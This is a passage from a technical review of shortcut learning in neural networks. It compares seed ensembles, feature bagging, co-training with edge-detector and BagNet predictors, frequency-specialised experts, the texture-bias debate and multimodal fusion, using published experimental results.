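| 1 | (1, 0), label + | (0, 1) and (0, −1), label − | φ₁ |
| 2 | (−1, 0), label + | (0, 1) and (0, −1), label − | φ₁ |
| 3 | (0, 1), label − | (1, 0) and (−1, 0), label + | φ₂ |
| 4 | (0, −1), label − | (1, 0) and (−1, 0), label + | φ₂ |

Each source is easy to classify on its own. For source 1, the rule "answer + when φ₁ is above 0.5" is always right. But no straight line separates all four points by class, so the best linear classifier for the mixture misclassifies the rarest point.

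Suppose the sources make up 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% of the training data. Then (1, 0) accounts for 27.5% of the examples, (−1, 0) for 22.5%, and the other two points for 25% each. The best classifier misclassifies the examples at (−1, 0) and uses the rule for source 1, which ignores φ₂. If training keeps only the features that reduce the loss, it discards φ₂. A new linear classifier later trained on source 3 can then reach at most 75% accuracy with φ₁, although φ₂ would have given 100% and source 3 supplied a quarter of the original data.

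The example explains how a feature can go missing, but it gives limited support for random-seed ensembles. The proportions of the mixture determine which feature survives, so four networks trained on this mixture would all sacrifice the same point and lose φ₂. The seed could affect the outcome only if two points tied for rarest, and Yang and colleagues note that exact ties have negligible probability. In real training, near-ties and the random order of the data might make the seed matter, but the example includes neither.

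The evidence for using several seeds comes from an experiment that held total pretraining roughly constant. It compared one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 450,000 steps with four ResNet-50s that were trained from different seeds for 100,000 steps each and then joined. Both scored about 78% on ImageNet. With a linear probe on iNaturalist, the single network scored 33.7% and the four joined networks scored 42.9%. Five networks trained for 80,000 steps each reached 46.2%.

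The paper's abstract reports that using four networks improved transfer accuracy by 9% with no extra pretraining compute. That figure is the gain on iNaturalist in percentage points, which is 27% relative to the single network's score. The gain was about 6 points on CIFAR-100 and about 2 on CIFAR-10.

"No extra cost" also applies only to pretraining. The joined network has four times as many parameters, takes about four times as much computation to run, and gives the linear probe four times as many features. In Zhang and Bottou's table, extra features accounted for a little under half of a similar gain. Shorter training may also have helped, if long training removes features. The experiment is good practical evidence for training several networks briefly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds.

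### When the seed decides

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) offer a theory of when networks trained from different seeds learn different features. The data must have what they call "multi-view" structure, in which each label has several features and any one of them is usually enough to identify the label. A picture of a car, for instance, may show headlights, wheels and windows.

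Their simplest example has two labels with two features each. The first label's features are v₁ and v₂. Both are present in 80% of that label's examples, only v₁ in 10%, and only v₂ in the other 10%. The second label's features, v₃ and v₄, are distributed the same way. Every example also contains one feature of the wrong label, at a tenth of the normal strength.

Early in training, a network learns one feature for each label, say v₁ and v₃. These features are enough to classify 90% of the examples, which then supply almost no training signal. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn v₂ and v₄, so it memorises those examples using incidental noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training examples and 90% on new ones. This is gradient starvation again, but here the feature the network learns and the one it misses are both useful.

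Because v₁ and v₂ are equally strong and equally common, the random starting parameters determine which one a network learns, each with probability one half. The chance that five networks all learn the same feature for a given label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With ten networks it is 0.2%. Once the ensemble includes both features, it can classify the examples that a single network misses. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer networks and data with many labels.

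They also compared separate and joint training on CIFAR-100. Single networks of one standard design had an average accuracy of 71.7%. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks raised this to 76.9%. Training the same ten as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size. On artificial data without multi-view structure, ensembles brought little or no improvement, even when the individual networks varied more from seed to seed.

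This accounts for Shah and colleagues' results on both datasets. The five-band features were interchangeable, so the seed determined which one the network learned. The noisy feature was much simpler than the seven-band features, so the seed made no difference. Allen-Zhu and Li state that their result relies on features being "symmetric" in this sense.

The theory may also apply to language models. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens, or pieces of text, and extrapolated how far different methods could lower the prediction loss. They estimated a limit of 3.43 for a single model as its size grows, and 3.34 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, differing only in their seeds, as more models are added. An ensemble of just three such models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model.

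Kim and colleagues cite the multi-view theory to explain their ensembles' lower loss. But a lower loss is weak evidence for the theory because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, averaging can reduce cross-entropy without improving any answers. Kim and colleagues' ensembles also did better on question-answering tests. However, they measured the loss on text from the same source as the training data, so we can't tell from it whether the ensembles relied less on shortcuts.

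### An ensemble can also vote for the shortcut

In the car example, a network that looks for wheels gives a weak output when a picture shows none, so it hardly affects the average. But a network that relies on the ground as a shortcut confidently outputs "camel" when a cow stands on sand, so one network that uses the outline may not be enough to correct the average.

Suppose each seed produces a network that relies on the outline with probability p, and otherwise one that relies on the ground. With two labels and equally confident networks, the ensemble is right about the cow on sand only if most of its members use the outline. If p is 70%, the chance of such a majority among five networks is 84%. If p is 30%, the chance is 16%, which is lower than the 30% chance that a single network is right. Adding more networks makes the ensemble more likely to follow whichever feature a single network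 is more likely to use.

In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) ran a small controlled test. The pictures showed handwritten digits as black silhouettes on photographic backgrounds. In training, each of the ten digits had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could name the digit by recognising the background alone. This shortcut was very easy with one background per digit and hard with 64. For testing, Hidayat reassigned the sets to different digits.

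| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | little further gain |

With eight backgrounds per digit, the ensemble also gave the answer matching the background less often than a single network did (16.3% vs. 26.9% of cases). With only one or two backgrounds per digit, single networks almost always gave that answer, and ensembles did not help. In some of these settings, ensembles did slightly worse than a single network, as expected from the voting argument.

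The 17-point gain is the largest that Hidayat found with reassigned backgrounds, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 27 points, and it comes from a very small network trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain at any difficulty was 5.3 points. At eight backgrounds per digit, cross-entropy gave about 38% for one network and 37% for eight. In another comparison, with sixteen backgrounds per digit, one larger network beat two smaller ones by 25 points, although the total number of parameters was nearly the same. The finding that gains appear only at intermediate difficulty is more convincing than the size of the gain.

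An ensemble can succeed even when every member is wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and indoors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. Two networks use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the ground and the other on the fur. They then receive a picture of a brown dog on grass.

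| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and ground | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The networks' average is right even though each network is wrong, because their shortcuts point to different wrong answers. Lin and colleagues confirmed the benefit on digits with several colour cues, where individual networks relied on different cues and their ensemble did better on shifted data. The benefit requires at least three labels, since with two there is only one wrong answer, and networks that have learned different shortcuts. In Hidayat's pictures, networks that all recognised the same background would give the same wrong digit.

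The same reasoning applies to accuracy on subgroups. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, 2023) found that ensembles of identical networks improved accuracy most on the classes where a single network did worst. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that, on facial and medical images, ensembles benefited some groups of people more than others. The paper attributed this to the networks' predictions varying more within some groups than within others. These findings are compatible, because averaging can correct errors only where the networks disagree.

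Random seeds diversify features when several features are so close in predictivity and availability that the starting parameters or the order of the examples can lead the network to learn any of them. This overcomes a shortcut only if the core feature is one of them and enough of the networks learn it to outweigh the rest. If a grassy background fills most of the picture, probably no other feature comes close to it. Five seeds might then give five networks that differ in how they use coat colour and texture but all rely on the grass. To get a different result, we would have to remove the grass or penalise its use.

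## What happens when each predictor is confined to a known class of features?

If researchers know in advance which features will compete, they can train a separate predictor on each class of features and keep the easy feature away from the other predictors. Researchers in language processing tried this long before anyone did it with deep image networks, and their two main methods are still in use.

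### Two precedents

*Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning* (Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum, 2006) describes a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the 1990s to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. It drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. During training a ditch had always been on the right, and the network had learned to steer mostly by the ditch. It also had features that responded weakly to the edges of the road, but had not learned to steer by them.

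Sutton and his co-authors reproduced the effect with logistic regression, a classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Ten weak features x₁ to x₁₀ varied independently, and the probability of a positive label was σ(x₁ + … + x₁₀), where σ is again the sigmoid function. An eleventh feature summarised the other ten:

x_S = α(x₁ + … + x₁₀) + a little noise.

When α is zero, x_S is pure noise. As α grows, x_S comes closer to giving the whole sum in a single number. The researchers trained the classifier with x_S present and then removed it at test time. Removing it made no difference for small α, but accuracy dropped sharply for larger α, even though the ten weak features still contained all the information needed for the classification.

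Their remedy, feature bagging, was to divide the features into groups, train a model on each group and average the models. They tested it on news text in two tasks, finding the names of people, places and organisations, and marking noun phrases. For the names, one model used fragments of words and the other used lists of known names. Both also used basic features, such as the word itself.

| Task | One model, basic features | One model, all features | Two models combined |
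|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 81.52 | 85.45 | 86.61 |
| Noun phrases | 89.60 | 94.34 | 94.77 |

The figures are F1 scores. The gains are small, but extra capacity cannot explain them, because the rule Sutton and colleagues used to combine the two models is mathematically equivalent to averaging their weights in a single model of the original kind. Ordinary training on all the features could have produced those weights but did not. Reduced overfitting may explain part of the gain, since averaging roughly halves the weight of any feature that only one model has. Sutton and colleagues did not test on text in which the strong features were missing, where the method should help most.

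The other precedent adds unlabelled data. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify university web pages, for instance as faculty home pages, from a few labelled examples. Each page has two kinds of evidence, or views: the words on the page and the words in links to it. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests a faculty member, and so does "my advisor" in a link. Co-training uses a separate predictor for each view, and each predictor labels new pages for the other to train on.

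The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that either view is enough by itself to determine the label, so if x₁ and x₂ are the two views of a page, there are rules f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = the correct label for every page that can occur. The second is that the views are independent given the label, so once we know that a page is a faculty page, its words don't help predict the links to it.

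To see why independence matters, suppose that 20% of all pages are faculty pages, but that the share is 70% among pages reached by "my advisor" links. The link-based predictor labels every page reached by such a link "faculty", and 30% of those labels are wrong. If the views are independent, the words on the wrongly labelled pages are like those on a random sample of non-faculty pages. The word-based predictor is then trained on labels with random errors, which largely average out over enough pages. If many of the wrongly labelled pages instead belonged to financial advisers, it would learn that "pension" indicates a professor. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under their assumptions, even a slightly useful starting predictor can be improved to any desired accuracy using only unlabelled examples, provided that the right rule can be learned from randomly mislabelled data.

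They also acknowledged that the theorem makes the independence assumption look implausible. If it held, the unlabelled pages would leave only four candidate rules: the correct one, its opposite, and the two that give every page the same label. A shortcut also breaks the assumption that each view is sufficient to determine the label, since ground and outline cannot both be sufficient if some cows stand on sand.

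### Keeping a feature away from an image network

A photograph has no parts that can be separated as easily as word lists and word fragments, so Jain and colleagues made their shape predictors with two edge detectors. The Sobel filter calculates how quickly brightness changes around each pixel and produces a grey picture in which strong edges are bright. The Canny detector smooths the picture, then keeps only the brightness changes that pass a threshold or connect to ones that do, producing a line drawing in pure black and white. Both discard colour.

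Neither Sobel nor Canny edge detection removes texture completely. Sobel edges keep some of it, because a faint change in brightness leaves a faint line. Canny edges keep less, but a zebra's stripes are as sharp as its outline and would pass the threshold too.

For texture, the researchers changed the network instead of the picture. They used a small version of BagNet, an architecture whose early layers compute features from small patches and whose later layers never combine neighbouring positions. The network can detect fur and a hoof but not how they are arranged. In STL-10, a set of 96-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes, each patch was 20 pixels wide and covered about 4% of the picture. A patch that size can contain a whole eye or wheel, so the network can still use small shapes, and it can also use colour. In CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, each patch covered about a tenth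 of the picture.

A third way is to filter by frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying gradual shading and high frequencies carrying fine detail. A filter removes some of these patterns and rebuilds the picture from the rest. This also divides features imperfectly, because a sharp outline needs waves of every frequency. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) cites a finding by Yin and colleagues that networks still reached about 60% accuracy on ImageNet with either the high or the low frequencies strongly filtered out, so both bands contain plenty of information about the label.

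In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each feature class remains after such treatments. On 800 ImageNet pictures, they measured texture by local variation and high-frequency energy, and shape by how well the edges matched the original's.

| Treatment | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter (smooths surfaces, spares strong edges) | 52% | 80% |
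| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Cutting the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces | 100% | 18% |

Jain and his co-authors also used the bilateral filter, at milder settings, as the first step in their Canny procedure. Removing half of the texture also removed a fifth of the shape, so anyone who confines a predictor this way has to choose between leaving texture in the input and damaging the shape.

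### Shape and texture with a hundred labels per class

Jain and colleagues trained each kind of predictor on only 100 labelled pictures per class, then calculated the correlation between two predictors' successes on the test pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that both were right on exactly the same pictures, and 0 would mean that their errors overlapped no more than their accuracies alone would produce. In the table below, "standard" is an ordinary network trained on the original pictures, and two predictors of the same kind differ only in their random seed.

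| Pair (STL-10) | Correlation | Accuracy separately | Accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard + standard | 0.55 | 53.73%, 55.38% | 57.06% |
| Canny + Canny | 0.52 | 56.29%, 54.99% | 58.23% |
| BagNet + BagNet | 0.49 | 52.04%, 50.34% | 53.42% |
| Standard + Canny | 0.31 | 53.73%, 56.29% | 60.96% |
| Canny + BagNet | 0.21 | 56.29%, 52.04% | 61.42% |

These correlations and accuracies imply that the two standard networks are both wrong on about 34% of the pictures, and Canny and BagNet on about 26%. Merging is least likely to help when both predictors are wrong, so the second pair had more to gain, and it achieved some of that gain. But it beat the pair of a standard network and a Canny predictor by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit came from adding a shape predictor, whichever model it was paired with.

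On CIFAR-10, Sobel with BagNet reached only 55.14% accuracy, although the pair's correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.60 for two standard networks. Of the pairs the researchers highlight, only Canny with BagNet had a lower correlation. Two standard networks reached 54.02%, and a standard network with a Sobel predictor reached 58.21%. BagNet alone reached only 42.22%, and adding a predictor that fails on different images doesn't help much if it fails on many more of them.

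The same problem grew with more labelled data. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, combining Sobel with BagNet added 6.8 points to the accuracy of the better of the two, while combining two standard networks added 3.0. But the standard networks started at about 60% and the restricted ones at about 52%, so the standard pair was still more accurate, at 63.36% compared with 59.41%. With enough labels, restricting the features can lower each predictor's accuracy by more than the added diversity recovers.

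### Letting the predictors teach each other

The larger gains came from co-training. Both predictors labelled a pool of unlabelled pictures. For each class, the researchers took the most confident labels from each predictor in turn, including any on which the two conflicted, and retrained both predictors with them. They repeated this twenty times, adding another 5% of the pool each time. Finally, they trained a standard network from scratch on the original labels and those the two predictors had produced.

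On CIFAR-10, this final network reached 74.25% with Sobel and BagNet as teachers and 65.10% with two standard networks. The BagNet's own score rose from 42.22% to 73.91%. On STL-10, the final network reached 67.33% with Canny and BagNet as teachers and 61.16% with two standard networks. Merging the predictors was much less effective, even after each had trained further on its own confident labels (self-training). Merging Sobel and BagNet after self-training gave 65.68% on CIFAR-10.

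Sobel with an ordinary network reached 73.83% on CIFAR-10, almost as high as Sobel with BagNet, and even two Sobel predictors with different seeds reached 68.47%, so these results do not depend on a strict division between shape and texture. The advantage over two standard networks also shrank with more labels. On STL-10 it was 6 points with 1,000 labelled pictures, 4.5 with 2,000 and less than 1 with 3,000. With 4,000, the two standard networks were ahead by 1.4 points, roughly the margin of error.

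Co-training also reduces the diversity it starts from. The two predictors' successes became more correlated as training went on, as one would expect when they learn from a shared set of labels. Co-training can therefore improve accuracy while making disagreement between the predictors less useful as a warning.

### A tint, a hair colour and an unlabelled pool

Unlike the experiments above, two others by Jain and colleagues used deliberate shortcuts. In the first, they tinted every labelled STL-10 picture according to its class and left the unlabelled and test pictures untinted. In the second, networks classified celebrity photographs from CelebA as male or female. The labelled pictures showed 500 blond women and 500 men who were not blond, so hair colour was enough to tell the two classes apart. The unlabelled pool had equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and hair colour, and a rule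 based on hair colour alone would have scored about 50% on the test set.

The edge detectors remove most colour information, while a BagNet retains it. The last column of the table below comes from a further test in which the unlabelled pool, like the labelled data, contained only blond women and non-blond men.

| Accuracy | Tinted STL-10 | CelebA, balanced pool | CelebA, skewed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
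| Canny, self-trained | 57.31% | 85.73% | 80.47% |
| BagNet, self-trained | 13.53% | 64.89% | 69.21% |
| These two merged | 48.30% | 84.06% | not reported |
| Canny after co-training | 57.74% | 89.64% | 82.17% |
| BagNet after co-training | 55.33% | 91.44% | 76.52% |
| New network taught by Canny alone | 57.81% | 86.55% | 76.61% |
| New network taught by both | 57.85% | 91.99% | 78.53% |

Merging the finished predictors did not remove the shortcut. Even with the best of three merging rules, the merged pair was less accurate than the Canny predictor alone in both datasets, and on the tinted pictures it lost 9 points. The BagNet had learned the tint and almost nothing else, and merging adds its errors to the result without correcting them.

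Co-training did correct them. The Canny predictor could not use the tint, so it labelled the untinted pictures by their outlines. To fit those labels, the BagNet had to learn something other than colour, and its accuracy rose from 13.53%, barely above chance, to 55.33%. Self-training could not do this because the BagNet learned from its own mistakes. On CelebA, self-training even lowered the BagNet's accuracy, from 69.35% to 64.89%, presumably because the BagNet labelled blond men as women and then trained on those labels.

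The texture predictor, BagNet, helped on only one of the two datasets. On the tinted pictures, a new network taught by both predictors was no better than one taught by Canny alone. On CelebA, using both teachers added more than 5 points, and the improvement was concentrated among women who were not blond. The network taught by both predictors classified 87% of them correctly, against 77% for a network taught by Canny alone and 35% for one taught by BagNet alone. So a predictor that relies heavily on a shortcut may also have learned something useful, which combining it with another predictor can bring out.

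How much the shortcut weakened depended largely on the unlabelled pool. When the pool had the same skew as the labelled data, the final network reached 78.53% instead of 91.99%. That is below the 80.90% that a Canny predictor had reached from the labelled pictures alone. The BagNet still gained 7 points over its original accuracy, and the Canny predictor gained a little over 1. The researchers attribute the remaining benefit to the Canny predictor's errors. Because it could not detect hair colour, it labelled some blond women "male", and those wrong labels discouraged the BagNet from relying on hair colour.

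This is a serious limit, since people usually collect unlabelled pictures in the same way as labelled ones. If a wildlife project labels a thousand photographs from its cameras and leaves a million unlabelled, those million show cows on the same grass. Co-training helps most when the unlabelled pictures come from more varied places than the labelled ones, and whoever uses it has to know that they do.

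### Predictors for damaged pictures

Other researchers have used specialised predictors against a different problem, pictures damaged by noise, blur or weather. A feature such as fine fur texture fails here because the damage destroys it, even if it was soundly connected to the label. The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet test pictures at five strengths. Its corruption error is scaled so that AlexNet, an early network, scores 100, and lower is better.

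In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained eight networks, each on a different version of the picture. One network received the original, and the other seven each received one processed version: two kinds of edge map, greyscale, embossed, blurred and sharpened copies, and a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail. The researchers trained all eight only on undamaged pictures and averaged their outputs.

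| Networks | Error on clean pictures | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24.37% | 76.21 |
| Eight, differing in seed | 21.50% | 70.43 |
| Eight, with different inputs | 21.61% | 67.85 |

The two ensembles had the same size and architecture, so neither factor explains the difference in their results. An ordinary ensemble reduced the corruption error by 5.8, and using different inputs reduced it by a further 2.6, with almost no loss of performance on clean pictures.

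In the main experiments, networks estimated properties such as depth or surface orientation at every pixel of indoor scenes. The network with blurred input contributed most when the picture was noisy, and the one with sharpened input contributed most when the contrast had changed. Yeo and colleagues also tried giving a single network all the versions of each picture at once. It made larger errors on damaged pictures than the separate networks did, although it had the same information. This is consistent with gradient starvation, but the single network also had only about an eighth of the parameters.

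Saikia and colleagues used just two predictors and changed their training pictures instead of filtering their inputs. One trained on pictures with added noise and blur, which make fine detail unreliable. It also had a penalty on abrupt changes in the output of its first layer:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ (|x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j)| + |x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j)|),

where x_(i,j) is the response at row i and column j, and the sum runs over all positions and all of the layer's feature maps. The other predictor trained on pictures with altered contrast, which mostly affects low frequencies. The names are confusing here. The "high-frequency expert" handles high-frequency damage well precisely because it relies *less* on high-frequency features than an ordinary network does.

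The specialised pair had a corruption error of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for an ordinary pair, and was also slightly better on clean pictures. But the ordinary pair had not trained on the extra noise, blur and contrast changes, all of which also occur in the test. In a smaller but fairer experiment with 100 classes, both members of the ordinary pair trained on all the extra distortions, and the pair was wrong on 29.0% of the damaged pictures. Dividing the distortions between the two members reduced this by 0.6 points, to 28.4%, and adding the penalty to one of them reduced it by another 2.5 points, to 25.9%.

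The method also lowered the average error in real fog, rain, snow and sandstorms from 16.2% to 14.5%. It gained only 1.5 points on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, which are closer to the cow on the beach. The researchers expected this, since a frequency band does not correspond to a pose or a background.

### Is texture really the shortcut?

Much of this work assumes that image networks rely too heavily on texture. The idea goes back to a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who used software to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to go by shape.

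Burgert and colleagues object to the test. The "texture" in those pictures also included colour and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to use. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A forced choice between two conflicting cues also shows only which cue a network favours, and the network might still depend heavily on the other one in ordinary pictures.

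They therefore weakened one feature class at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept. They used the treatments described above and added a 3 × 3 shuffle, which disturbs the overall shape but leaves larger parts of the object intact. Twenty people did the same task.

| Share of accuracy kept | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
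| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |

By this measure, the basic network relied mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. Better training reduced that reliance without changing the architecture.

The evidence against texture bias is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the treatments were not equally strong. The filter left about half of the measured texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape and added artificial edges between the pieces. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% must come from that difference. The researchers acknowledge that none of their treatments removes a feature completely. When they weakened two feature classes at once, networks did better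 with only shape left than with only texture, which supports their conclusion more directly.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) still start from the older view that convolutional networks are biased towards texture, and they measure success with the same pictures, in which shape and texture conflict. Their method, which modifies a single network, reduced the share of answers that matched the texture from 55% to 30%, but the share that matched the shape rose only from 19% to 30%. Many of the answers that no longer matched the texture did not match the shape either, so suppressing one feature class does not guarantee that a network learns the intended one.

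The dispute has limited bearing on combinations of predictors. If Burgert and colleagues are right, a BagNet is more accurately called a predictor of local detail and colour, because its patches are large enough to show the local shapes that ordinary networks rely on. The results on tinted pictures hold either way, since they required only that the Canny predictor could not use the tint. A designer needs to know which predictors have no access to a suspected shortcut, and broad labels such as "shape" and "texture" are a poor guide to that.

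The labels also transfer badly between domains. When Burgert and his co-authors repeated their test on other kinds of images, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and housing estates differ in texture, so a satellite-image predictor confined to outlines would lose much of the useful evidence.

### When the slow waves are the shortcut

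In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that fine detail is more dependable than low frequencies in pictures whose labels depend on texture, including tissue slides, textiles and types of ground. People who divide pictures by frequency often assume the opposite, that fine detail is fragile and the low frequencies hold the dependable shapes. The researchers removed one frequency band after another from both training and test pictures and trained a new network each time. They also measured how much accuracy a trained network lost when a single band was missing.

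Networks trained on the full pictures got most of their accuracy from the few lowest frequencies, which carry things like shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies raised accuracy on ordinary test pictures by up to 10%. For tissue slides, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%, close to the 90% reached by other researchers' model, which was more than ten times larger and pretrained on such slides. On pictures with artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, accuracy improved by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, removing the lowest frequencies made almost no difference on ordinary test pictures.

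The gain on ordinary test pictures is unusual because a shortcut normally helps there. Shah and colleagues had found a similar loss from a shortcut, but only in artificial data. Part of the gain in the new experiments may have come from rescaling rather than from removing a competing feature. The researchers standardised each set of pictures again after filtering. Low frequencies hold most of a picture's energy, so removing them before standardising makes the remaining detail larger relative to the network's input range, which would make fine detail easier for the network to use.

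Some large pretrained models had the same weakness, to different degrees. Removing the lowest frequencies improved the accuracy of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, at classifying types of ground by up to 1.5% on ordinary pictures and 4% on damaged ones. The accuracy of its larger successor, DINOv3, on ordinary pictures stayed level at first and then fell. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply as soon as the low frequencies were removed, so for that model they were not a shortcut that filtering could simply remove.

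A predictor made robust to noise by Saikia and colleagues' method could therefore be a bad choice for tissue slides, because it would rely even more on the misleading frequencies. Retraining with one band removed is a practical way to find out which band misleads, but a designer who checks accuracy only on ordinary test pictures may wrongly keep that band. On satellite and galaxy images, Şirin and colleagues found that removing the low frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but raised accuracy on damaged pictures by 3% to 7%.

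## What do separately trained predictors for image, sound and text show?

The feature classes in a photograph are hard to separate completely. Video largely avoids this problem because its pictures and soundtrack are separate recordings. A predictor that receives only the soundtrack cannot use the grass in the pictures. Researchers call channels such as pictures and sound modalities, and have compared two main ways of using several at once.

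In joint training, each channel has its own encoder, a subnetwork that turns the raw input into features. The encoders feed a shared classifier, and one loss trains everything together:

loss = ℓ(C(φ₁(x₁), φ₂(x₂)), y),

where x₁ and x₂ are the channels, φ₁ and φ₂ are the encoders and C is the classifier. In late fusion, each channel has a complete network with its own loss, and a rule such as averaging merges the finished outputs. Many papers also use "late fusion" for a jointly trained network whose channels meet just before the last layer. Here it always means separate training.

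Nearly all of these experiments use ordinary test data. They can show that joint training leaves useful features unused, but they provide little evidence about whether late fusion overcomes a shortcut.

### Joint networks that lose to a single channel

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that a joint network often does worse than a single-channel network, even though it could match that network by giving the other channels zero weight. They used Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 videos of 400 human actions, with three channels: the video frames, the sound, and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames.

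| Channels | Joint network | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (frames) |
| Flow and sound | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (frames) |

The joint networks usually had higher training accuracy than the best single channel, so the problem was overfitting. The channels also overfit at different rates, and sound was the worst. Wang, Tran and Feiszli therefore gave each channel an extra classifier with its own loss, and gave more weight to losses that improved validation results with little overfitting. In the network combining frames and sound, the weights were 0.63 for the frames, 0.01 for the sound and 0.36 for the joint classifier. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, two percentage points above frames alone, so the sound did contain useful information.

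Whether joint training helps depends on the data. It also scored lower than training on frames alone on a set of sports videos (60.2% vs. 62.7%), but on a set of everyday sounds it reached an average precision of 36.5, against 29.1 for the soundtrack alone. When a joint network scores lower than one of its channels, this shows that joint training went wrong, but not that merging the outputs of separate networks would have done better.

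The effect persists in newer systems. *SiMO* (2026) reports that a jointly trained detector using cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, did worse than one using LiDAR alone. In *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025), text alone beat most simple combinations of text and pictures on a set of Twitter posts.

### How one channel crowds out another

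*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that joint training can neglect a channel even when each channel predicts the label well on its own. In the paper's model, each label has one feature in each channel. In a small fraction μᵣ of examples, channel r's signal is too weak to identify the label. A network trained on channel r alone learns that channel's features and is wrong on about that fraction of examples.

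In the joint network, the features for a label start with slightly different strengths because the starting parameters are random. Early in training, each feature grows at a rate proportional to its current strength raised to a power of two or more. If two features start at 0.011 and 0.010 and the power is two, the weaker one is only at about 0.1 when the stronger one reaches 1. By then the stronger feature classifies most of the training examples, and gradient starvation keeps the weaker one from catching up.

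If channel r wins with probability pᵣ, the joint network's error is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂.

If μ₁ is 2%, μ₂ is 6% and p₁ is 75%, the joint network is wrong on 3% of examples, while a network using only the first channel is wrong on 2%. The joint network's error rate is a weighted average of the two channels' error rates, so in this model joint training never beats the better channel. But if the weak signals occur independently, both channels are weak on only 0.12% of examples, and an ideal combination would be wrong only on those.

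The proof assumes that units respond very little to small inputs, which lets a small lead grow, and that no feature depends on both channels at once. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a practical test with about 600,000 products, each with a photograph and a title. The best single-channel model beat the joint one. For some labels, such as "fabric", the joint model's photograph encoder scored zero, although a model trained only on photographs had learned something about them.

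Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured how much a trained network depends on each channel. Their networks have one branch per channel. The branches exchange information at several layers, and each produces its own answer. Let A₀ be the accuracy of branch 0 in normal operation, and A₀′ its accuracy when the researchers replace the information from channel 1 with its average over the training data. The conditional utilisation rate of channel 1 given channel 0 is

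u(1 | 0) = (A₀ − A₀′) / A₀.

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. At those rates, a colour branch's accuracy would fall from 80% to about 30% without depth information, while a depth branch would lose less than one percentage point without colour.

Wu and colleagues also trained networks on two copies of the same channel. Many still relied mainly on one copy, but which one varied by chance. Networks trained on two different channels tended to rely more on the same one each time. Their explanation, the greedy learner hypothesis, is that a network relies on whichever channel it can learn from fastest and then stops learning from the other.

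A joint network can outperform the best single channel despite an imbalance. For gestures, the joint network reached 79.8% and the best single channel 77.6%. A low utilisation rate can mean that the network failed to learn from a channel or that the channel had little to add, and we cannot tell which from the rate alone.

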